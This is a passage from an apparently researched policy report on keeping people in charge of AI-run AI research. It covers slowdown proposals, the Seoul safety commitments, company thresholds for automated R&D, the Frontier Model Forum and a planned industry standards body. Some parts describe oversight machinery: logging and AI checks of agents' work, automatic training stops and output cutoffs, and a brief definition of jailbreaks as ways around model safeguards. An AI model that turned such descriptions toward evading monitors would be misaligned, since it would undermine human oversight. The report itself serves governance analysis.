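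Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries and leaves Chinese developers to a third step, coordination between governments. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. This makes a waiting period difficult to apply. A developer could keep a new model out of its own research for 60 days, but if it published the weights on the first day, every other company could use the model immediately. For open-weight developers, the rule would have to delay publication as well. Otherwise, a lab that could not afford to train a frontier model could still automate its research with a free one about six months behind.

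### Whether a domestic agreement is enough

Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He doesn't explicitly say that a slowdown within the United States would be enough, but Lifland reads him that way because the November essay says little about international coordination. Lifland replies, on behalf of the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

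Amodei disagrees with Lifland and his colleagues mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. He thinks an extra year or two would help greatly. They do not believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research.

The estimates of how quickly outsiders could catch up do not fully support either side. If outsiders keep advancing at the full rate, a seven-month lead provides seven months, less than Amodei's lower figure. If the 13-month estimate is right, a domestic slowdown could provide about a year, but neither estimate allows for several years. Lifland's case is therefore strong if safety needs many years, but nobody can yet check whether it does.

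According to Kumari (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*, Amodei warns that Chinese projects could move ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead. He wants to lengthen that lead, and believes this could be done over the next three to five years by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and preventing theft of model weights. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, though he considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

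Widening the US lead over China is difficult. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how Chinese companies can rent advanced US chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Beijing can also respond to tighter US controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which US manufacturers need for high-tech products.

Amodei expects that the incentive to defect from a broad international limit on the pace of AI could be enormous, and he sees narrower deals, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, as easier to reach. If talks with China failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume development only as fast as it must to avoid losing. Amodei proposes something close to this from the start.

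The two sides disagree less about the waiting period. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. His team considers these estimates highly uncertain. If they are roughly right, US labs could adopt the wait without China and still keep a lead, but they would lose much of it.

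### An agreement among the few leaders

An agreement may not need many members if few companies can afford to reach the frontier. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars. Only five companies had been able to spend that much by the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of the other three. An agreement between those two would cover most of the frontier and would be easier to negotiate and monitor than one between ten companies.

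The cost of leading doesn't stop companies with much less revenue from following closely, though. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, yet they stay within about seven months of the frontier. The argument for a small agreement therefore also depends on followers slowing down when the leaders do. *America First* says it is very plausible, though speculative, that coordination among US labs would also slow open models elsewhere.

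Wealthy companies outside a small agreement are a bigger problem for it than poor ones. Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for large training runs, and they could hire researchers impatient with the slower pace at a member company. In mid-2026, Second Thoughts judged that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model and saw no obvious reason to expect that it would. If that is still true, the others could start without Meta, but they would need a plan for when it caught up.

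Which companies have to join depends on how far behind the members they are and how long the agreement lasts. If members advance at two thirds of their former rate and outsiders at the full rate, an outsider that starts more than T/3 months behind will not catch up during an agreement lasting T months. A one-year agreement therefore needs to include every company within four months of the members, which probably means only US labs. A two-year agreement needs to include every company within eight months, and that covers the leading Chinese developers if they are seven months behind, as estimated.

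## The 2024 Seoul commitments

Twenty AI companies, including every leading US lab and three Chinese developers, have made the same public promise about dangerous models, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK and South Korean governments announced it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Labs that want to keep people in charge of AI research could try to add a clause to this promise instead of negotiating a new agreement. The commitments also provide more than two years of evidence about what companies do when they make the same promise but each decides how to keep it.

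### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed at first. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most capable developers, are not on either list.

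Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this applied to companies that had not already published one. More broadly, the signatories also promised to manage risks effectively, to be accountable for doing so, and to be suitably open with outsiders, including governments.

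The commitments mostly concern managing risks. Each company agrees to assess its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", it agrees not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

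Suppose a company declares it intolerable for a model to help an amateur make a nerve agent. If tests show that a new model can do this, and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the company must not release the model or develop it further. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, so as written it is stronger than Anthropic's statement of June 2026, which made a pause conditional on other labs.

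Each company chooses its own risk thresholds. It should take advice from its home government and others it trusts, "as appropriate", and explain how it reached its decision. One company could set its threshold at a risk of a thousand deaths and another at a million, and both would comply. Each company also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies must explain how outsiders take part in these judgements, "if at all", so a company that consults nobody can comply by saying so.

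The signatories did not appoint anyone to receive their frameworks, hear complaints or decide whether a company had kept its word, and they agreed no penalty for breaking it. They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. When journalists asked the UK government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The question was reasonable, because four leading developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Politico had reported a few weeks before Seoul that three of them had not yet done so.

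### Whether the promise covers AI-run research

The commitments do not name any kind of severe risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI R&D, so each company decides whether its framework should cover them.

A company could easily apply the commitments to AI-run research, because they cover a model's whole life, including training, and a threshold can be based on what a model can do. If a lab declared it intolerable for a model to run the lab's research without adequate safeguards, it would have promised to stop developing any such model it could not make safe.

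Without a threshold of this kind, a lab could hand all its research over to AI agents and still comply, as long as every model they produce tests below the lab's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments concern the risks of each model, not who makes the decisions that lead to it. The signatories also left "deploy" undefined, so a lab could argue that using an unreleased model for its own research isn't deployment, although this use matters most for human direction.

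### Thresholds for AI-run research in company frameworks

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed threshold. METR's *Published company policies* still listed that version as the latest in mid-November. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if the pace of AI progress doubles, or if it expects the pace to double, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic compares the pace with both the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI and the pace it would otherwise expect.

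In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, a lab would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The trend must also seem likely to make progress even faster. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace stays level or falls because other sources of progress are shrinking. Claude could therefore do much of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it could not replace the whole research staff.

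Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate, though Google does not give a number for "substantially". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

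OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category of risk. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it explained that such capabilities could create new challenges for human control. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. One way to reach the Critical threshold is for AI to deliver a generation of improvement in a fifth of the usual time and keep this up for several months. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it did.

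| Company and threshold | When a model crosses it | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | It could replace the whole research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards, risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress is substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
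| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do the work of any Google team improving AI | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it, and a safety case as above |
| OpenAI, High | It is worth a skilled engineer to every researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the usual time for several months | A halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |

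The security levels in the table use a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable attackers. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a use of the model is acceptably safe.

These thresholds would apply at very different times. If a new generation took 12 months before AI began to help, Anthropic's doubling would cut this to six months and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up to 2.4. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is close to Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's. The baselines also differ, so this comparison is only approximate.

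*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold comes too late, because a lab working at five times the normal speed for seven months could make 35 months of progress before reaching the threshold. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outside evaluator had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI never defined a generation of improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

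The other large US companies have been less specific. In their first frameworks, published in February 2025, Amazon listed automated AI R&D as one of its critical capabilities, and Microsoft treated AI research as part of a broader category, advanced autonomy. Meta's framework originally covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but Meta has since added provisions on loss of control. xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no data on AI R&D in xAI's evaluations and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

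### Security and reporting instead of human direction

None of the three detailed frameworks requires people to direct the research. Anthropic's comes closest, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour and training that departs from its published principles. This would help people find out what AI agents had done, but it would not require anyone to direct the agents' work.

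Anthropic's policy covers research without human direction. The company must include any model it uses internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. When Anthropic considers the automated R&D threshold crossed and its public report omits important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. These duties are useful, but a lab could fulfil all of them with no human researchers making decisions.

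Google's rules on further development are looser. When a model reaches either research level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or puts it to a high-risk internal use. It can develop the model further without making that judgement, but it must protect the weights. Letting a model run research would probably count as a high-risk use, so a committee would first have to accept a safety case, which could rely entirely on monitoring. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, calls the new governance section thin and concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

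OpenAI has made stronger statements outside its framework. In its September post ruling out fully autonomous self-improvement for now, it said that any decision to proceed must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", Business Today reported. In November it described safeguards for the research, internal use and release stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, that the work stops automatically if monitors detect a model online, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. The ability to stop research quickly is an important form of control, but people could have it without understanding the research or choosing its direction.

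### How many companies complied

An early edition of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's public list of the frameworks, includes OpenAI's original framework, which the company replaced in April 2025, so it shows roughly where the signatories stood soon after the Paris deadline. Eleven of the 20 had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other seven had published nothing that METR counted.

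METR later added Nvidia. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered frameworks from 12 companies, or 60% of the signatories, including a finished one from xAI. The eight without one were IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR did not count, along with Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories. Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework.

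The Future of Life Institute also grades quality. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies, and seven independent experts graded them in six areas against absolute standards. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai, which has no framework, received a D− mainly because of Chinese government rules. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

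The panel complained that even the better frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. It recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. The institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, chose the experts, and they decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The grades measure how good a framework is, which is a harder test than whether the company kept its promise at Seoul.

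Two cases led to public disputes. xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six. The Seoul text sets a clear deadline for frameworks, so this was one of the few failures that an outsider could establish from the dates alone. xAI faced criticism but no other consequence under the commitments.

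In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

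Both sides could find support in the text. Companies promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and to be open about how they carry out their commitments. They did not promise to publish results by the day of release, and they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive material. The signatories had not appointed a neutral judge to decide whether a delay of several weeks was reasonable.

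### Whether the frameworks changed any decision

The commitments probably helped spread safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the summit. The other nine of the 12 frameworks came later. Some of the companies behind those nine might have written one anyway, since laws in the European Union and the United States have begun to require similar documents.

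It is harder to show that a framework changed what a company did. The best evidence would be a company holding back a model only because it had crossed a published threshold. OpenAI's treatment of Astra comes closest. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI then released the model in stages and restricted its full cyber capabilities to a small group.

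Constantin reported that the new monitoring took up about 20% of the company's computing power. The threshold seems to have mattered, because OpenAI gave it as one of two reasons for the changes. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which might have forced a similar response without any framework. OpenAI also had to develop the safeguards for a Critical model while the model was on hold. It then decided itself that they were sufficient, although its testers had said they could not tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI's framework is older than the Seoul commitments, so the commitments deserve little of the credit for these changes.

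Thresholds for AI research provide less evidence. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had crossed its automated R&D threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed that it had postponed pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment, the kinds of measures its policy links to this threshold. The policy may have influenced the decision, but the order of events doesn't establish that it did.

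Meta's delay of its Muse model is the most promising case among the companies that wrote a framework after Seoul, but Mark Zuckerberg presented such caution as being in a company's own interest. The US government has acted more abruptly than any company has under its framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security.

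Several companies have changed their frameworks in ways that are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, some of them by making restraint depend on competitors. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rival has already gone ahead with an intolerable risk. Anthropic now expects that it might proceed with a model whose risks it judges significant in absolute terms, if the benefits justify it and rivals' models pose similar risks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, would have to approve that decision.

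Anthropic could reply that the signatories may revise their approach if they explain why, and it has explained its reasons at length. A critic could reply that companies may revise how they keep risks below their thresholds, but not whether they do so. The critic's reading seems closer to the wording, which permits changes only to the approach to meeting the promised outcomes. Still, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfil. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

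### What a clause on human direction would need

If the signatories added a promise that people will direct the research that produces frontier models, each company would define "direct" in its own framework. A researcher at one lab might choose every pretraining experiment, while an executive at another might approve a monthly list drawn up by AI agents. Both labs would comply, and the second would probably move faster. So the signatories would also have to agree on a list of decisions that people must make, as with any approval rule.

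The clause would also have to keep people in charge of work inside the lab before any model crosses a threshold. Under the present commitments, a company limits a model after finding that it is dangerous. By the time a lab found that its models could do all its research, it might have few people left who understood the work well enough to take it over again.

Someone other than the lab would need to check its log of human decisions. Companies promised at Seoul to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details that they cannot publish, and a lab could share its log this way. But the companies decide what is appropriate to share, and nobody has a duty to examine it. The signatories would have to name a reviewer, give it access and agree on what happens if it finds a breach. A court willing to treat a broken public promise as deception would still need the promise to be precise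 enough to tell whether the company had broken it.

A lab should also not be able to withdraw the clause by publishing a new version of its framework. Anthropic's framework went through five versions between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible for a company's own policy, but a rival that had slowed down because of the old version would fall behind before it could respond. The signatories could require several months' notice of any change, so the others have time to resume work on equal terms.

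The Seoul text offers one way to introduce a common rule, because the companies agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If the United States and China, for example, agreed on a limit to AI-run research, signatories in both countries would already have said that their frameworks should reflect it. This would not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign. Signatories without a framework have made the same promise, but they would first have to write one.

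## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

The companies that signed in Seoul did not appoint anyone to compare their safety frameworks or judge whether they had kept their commitments. Six of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that does some of this comparison. Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also been planning a new body to set standards for testing and auditing. Either organization could write a common definition of human-directed research but would have little power to make labs follow it.

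### How the Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

*Our mission* describes the Frontier Model Forum as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the US tax category for trade associations, and says that the Forum does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and a board of member representatives oversees the director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, and four of the six work in policy or public affairs. People in those jobs can probably commit a company to a joint paper more easily than to a change in how it trains models.

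The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 per member, while developing a leading model costs billions. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund for outside research financed by the founding companies and philanthropists. One project the fund supported produced a 322-question test of how well a model can help solve practical problems in virus research.

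To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform everything that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A developer seven months behind the leaders would usually meet this definition, because its newest model roughly matches the best models from seven months ago. The leading Chinese developers could therefore qualify on capability, and an agreement lasting two years would need to include them.

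In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also required from applicants both evidence of safety reviews that could delay or suspend a model's deployment and at least three years of financial support. A lab whose AI agents ran all its research could meet these criteria, because none of them concerns who directs the research.

### What members may tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, stays among members and covers three categories:

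- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it;
- "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model autonomy.

If Anthropic found that a new model could plan and finish a month-long research project without help, this would arguably count as model autonomy, so Anthropic could tell OpenAI but would not have to. The three categories do not seem to cover who chose the research questions, when the new model began work on its successor, or what Anthropic planned to train next. Rivals would need the first two facts to know whether Anthropic was following a rule on human direction.

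Widening the categories would raise legal questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions safeguards for intellectual property and antitrust compliance, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

The same update reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also plans to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. Members have good reason to take part, because a company that hears about an attack on a rival can prepare for it. But a lab that reports its own breach of a research rule only invites retaliation, so a cheating lab would stay silent and voluntary sharing would not shorten the detection lag. Only a duty to report, backed by some way of catching labs that don't, could shorten it. In a May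 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which involves formal notification.

### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists many papers on safety frameworks and a few on subjects close to automated AI R&D.

| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| What a framework contains | *Components of Safety Frameworks* (November 2024) |
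| Thresholds | *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025); *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) |
| Testing | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024); *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) |
| Safeguards | *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025); *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) |
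| Outside review | *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) |
| Subjects close to automated AI R&D | *Measuring Training Compute* (May 2024); *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026); *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) |

As of July 2026, no title on the list includes automated AI R&D, while biology and cyberattacks each have their own papers. The papers on thresholds may cover it, since several members have set thresholds for it. In May 2025 the Forum published a paper on an emerging consensus among companies about when a model's biological abilities call for further testing or stronger safeguards. A similar paper on AI research would be useful, because the members' thresholds for it differ so much.

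The Forum has also begun to produce common measurements. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of uses they open up, and how easy they are to discover and to deploy. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Epoch AI's scale of research autonomy would need the same test before an agreement could use it to cap AI-led research. If one lab's assessors rated a project as close collaboration and another's rated a similar project as led by AI, the same cap would allow the two labs different amounts of automation.

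### What the Forum cannot do

The Forum's public accounts of its mission, membership and information sharing mention no power to set binding rules or to inspect, punish or expel members. Its bylaws may allow the board to remove a member, as trade associations' bylaws often do, but this would be a mild penalty. The company would lose its board seat and access to the shared warnings, but could keep training and selling models, as xAI does without being a member.

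The board would also be a poor judge of its own members. Each company would have a reason to be lenient, because it could expect the others to review it one day, and a reason to be harsh, because it competes with the company under review.

Giving inspectors to the Forum might damage the information sharing it already does well, because companies are probably more willing to describe a weakness in their models to an association that cannot penalise them. This is an argument for putting enforcement in a separate body.

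### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs excellent engineers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September.

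Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and the companies could still change them. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

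Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest summary of the report. SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before deployment, rather than have the labs examine one another's models. It would also set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, decide what qualifications independent auditors need, and define how labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice.

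The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members want it to because they think the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has too few resources to examine frontier models thoroughly.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, and some of their representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

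A body that companies create and pay for would depend heavily on having independent leaders. The working group has considered Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, as chair, and Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Christiano advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people without ties to a lab understand frontier models well enough for such a role.

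The functions listed in the reports do not include limits on automated research. Testing models before deployment would not limit such research, because a lab can use a model in its own research long before releasing it, as Anthropic could while it held back Mythos.

Two of SAFA's planned functions could still help. It could define how voluntary commitments work, including when a waiting period starts, whether unfinished versions of a model count and what the exemption for safety research covers. It could also approve auditors, who could check a lab's records against that definition. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be an obvious place to start, although the other labs would first have to adopt something like it.

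### The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's members fund it, as SAFA's members would, but its authority comes mostly from law.

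The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which for almost all of them is FINRA. FINRA drafts rules and submits them to the government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. FINRA's examiners can demand a firm's records and question its staff. When a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

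Courts have limited expulsion because it is so severe. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The ruling came early in the case, but it suggests that a private body with the power to close a company needs government oversight.

| Feature | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
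|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for most brokerages | Voluntary | Apparently voluntary |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most of them | Sets no binding rules | No government role |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony | None described | Would set qualifications for outside auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None described | Not yet set out |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm must stop trading for the public | Loss of a seat and shared information | The lab could carry on |

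Voluntary membership would weaken a rule on human direction more than any other rule. If SAFA required a 60-day wait before a new model could work on its successor, labs would be most tempted to leave once AI did most of their research, just as the rule began to matter. Leaving would save a lab 60 days on every model, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA loses its business. A lab that wanted to race might therefore welcome expulsion.

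Fines could make an agreement last under conditions in which it would otherwise fail. Take the earlier example of a lab with an effective discount factor d of 0.855, which cheats if it can keep the breach secret for three quarters. If it must pay a fine F when it is caught, keeping the agreement pays when:

d^k × [(D − P) + (1 − d)F] ≥ D − C

With the payoffs from that example, 0.625 × (12 + 0.145F) must be at least 8, so the fine F must be at least 5.5, about half of what a quarter of restraint is worth. If cheating also improves the lab's odds of winning the race while the cheating lasts, as in the earlier variant, the fine has to be about 22, more than two quarters of restraint are worth. The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate that a modest fine may be enough when a head start has no lasting value and far too small when it does.

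The calculation assumes that the lab has to pay. SAFA could write fines into a contract with its members, but a company would have to agree to that contract and could refuse to renew it. FINRA's members cannot refuse its penalties and stay in the business.

SEC approval also protects people outside the industry, because the public can comment on a proposed rule and the SEC can reject one that serves only the members. SAFA could publish its drafts for comment, as the Forum has done with its jailbreak ratings, but nobody outside SAFA could overrule it.

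The comparison with brokerages has limits even if Congress gave SAFA the same powers as FINRA. FINRA works with detailed trade records and complaints from customers who lose money. A lab's customers cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent chose its experiments. SAFA's inspectors would first need labs to record, in a common format, who made each decision.

### Who should write the standards

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Washington to lead a global effort to set standards for AI systems that improve themselves, Stan reported. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for national and international standards. The collective action problem is a stronger argument for standards that governments enforce than for voluntary ones, because a lab may gain by ignoring voluntary standards.

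The request to Washington and the plan for SAFA could fit together if companies drafted the technical tests and governments decided which to require. FINRA and the SEC divide the work in a similar way, though only for firms under US law. Other countries would have to adopt the tests for their own labs. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped start and the Linux Foundation hosts, might also supply such tests. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards into specifications for practical assessments.

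The main arguments for letting industry draft the standards are speed and expertise. Labs have the engineers, computing power and unreleased models, and they know which measures a team could game. An industry body could adjust a waiting period within weeks of a change in how fast labs produce models, while a legislature might need a year or more. The executive order, which stalled within a single administration, supports this view.

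The Forum's record is less encouraging. It received its mandate to set up information sharing in July 2023 and took 20 months to get six companies to sign a voluntary agreement that benefits all of them. The jailbreak ratings came more than three years after the Forum's launch. A limit on research would require members to give something up, so they would probably take longer to agree on one, even if they can write tests quickly.

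Another objection is that firms would set rules that they already meet. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the dispute was over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a motive to object because Cohere competes with these labs, but the concern is reasonable. If every developer had to pay for a $10 million audit, it would cost a company with revenue of $50 billion 0.02% of that revenue, and a company with revenue of $100 million 10%. Stan also lists Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among recent critics of self-regulation.

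This worry about smaller rivals applies less to a limit on AI-run research, provided that it covers only models that advance the frontier. Such a limit would slow the companies that wrote it and leave companies like Cohere free to catch up. The greater danger is that the founders would choose a limit too loose to affect them. A 50% cap on AI-led research would have required no change from Anthropic in August 2026, when AI led 26% of its research. A 14-day wait would also change nothing, because Anthropic already waits that long. A 60-day wait would add 46 days to Anthropic's wait for each new frontier model, so adopting one would be better evidence that the founders were willing to restrain themselves.

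## The 2026 accords between AI companies and governments

The companies planning a private standards body originally wanted the US government to oversee it. In autumn 2026, six US companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that does not address who directs AI research. The British government proposed an international compact on human control of AI that same autumn, but nobody has signed it yet.

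### One accord with two names

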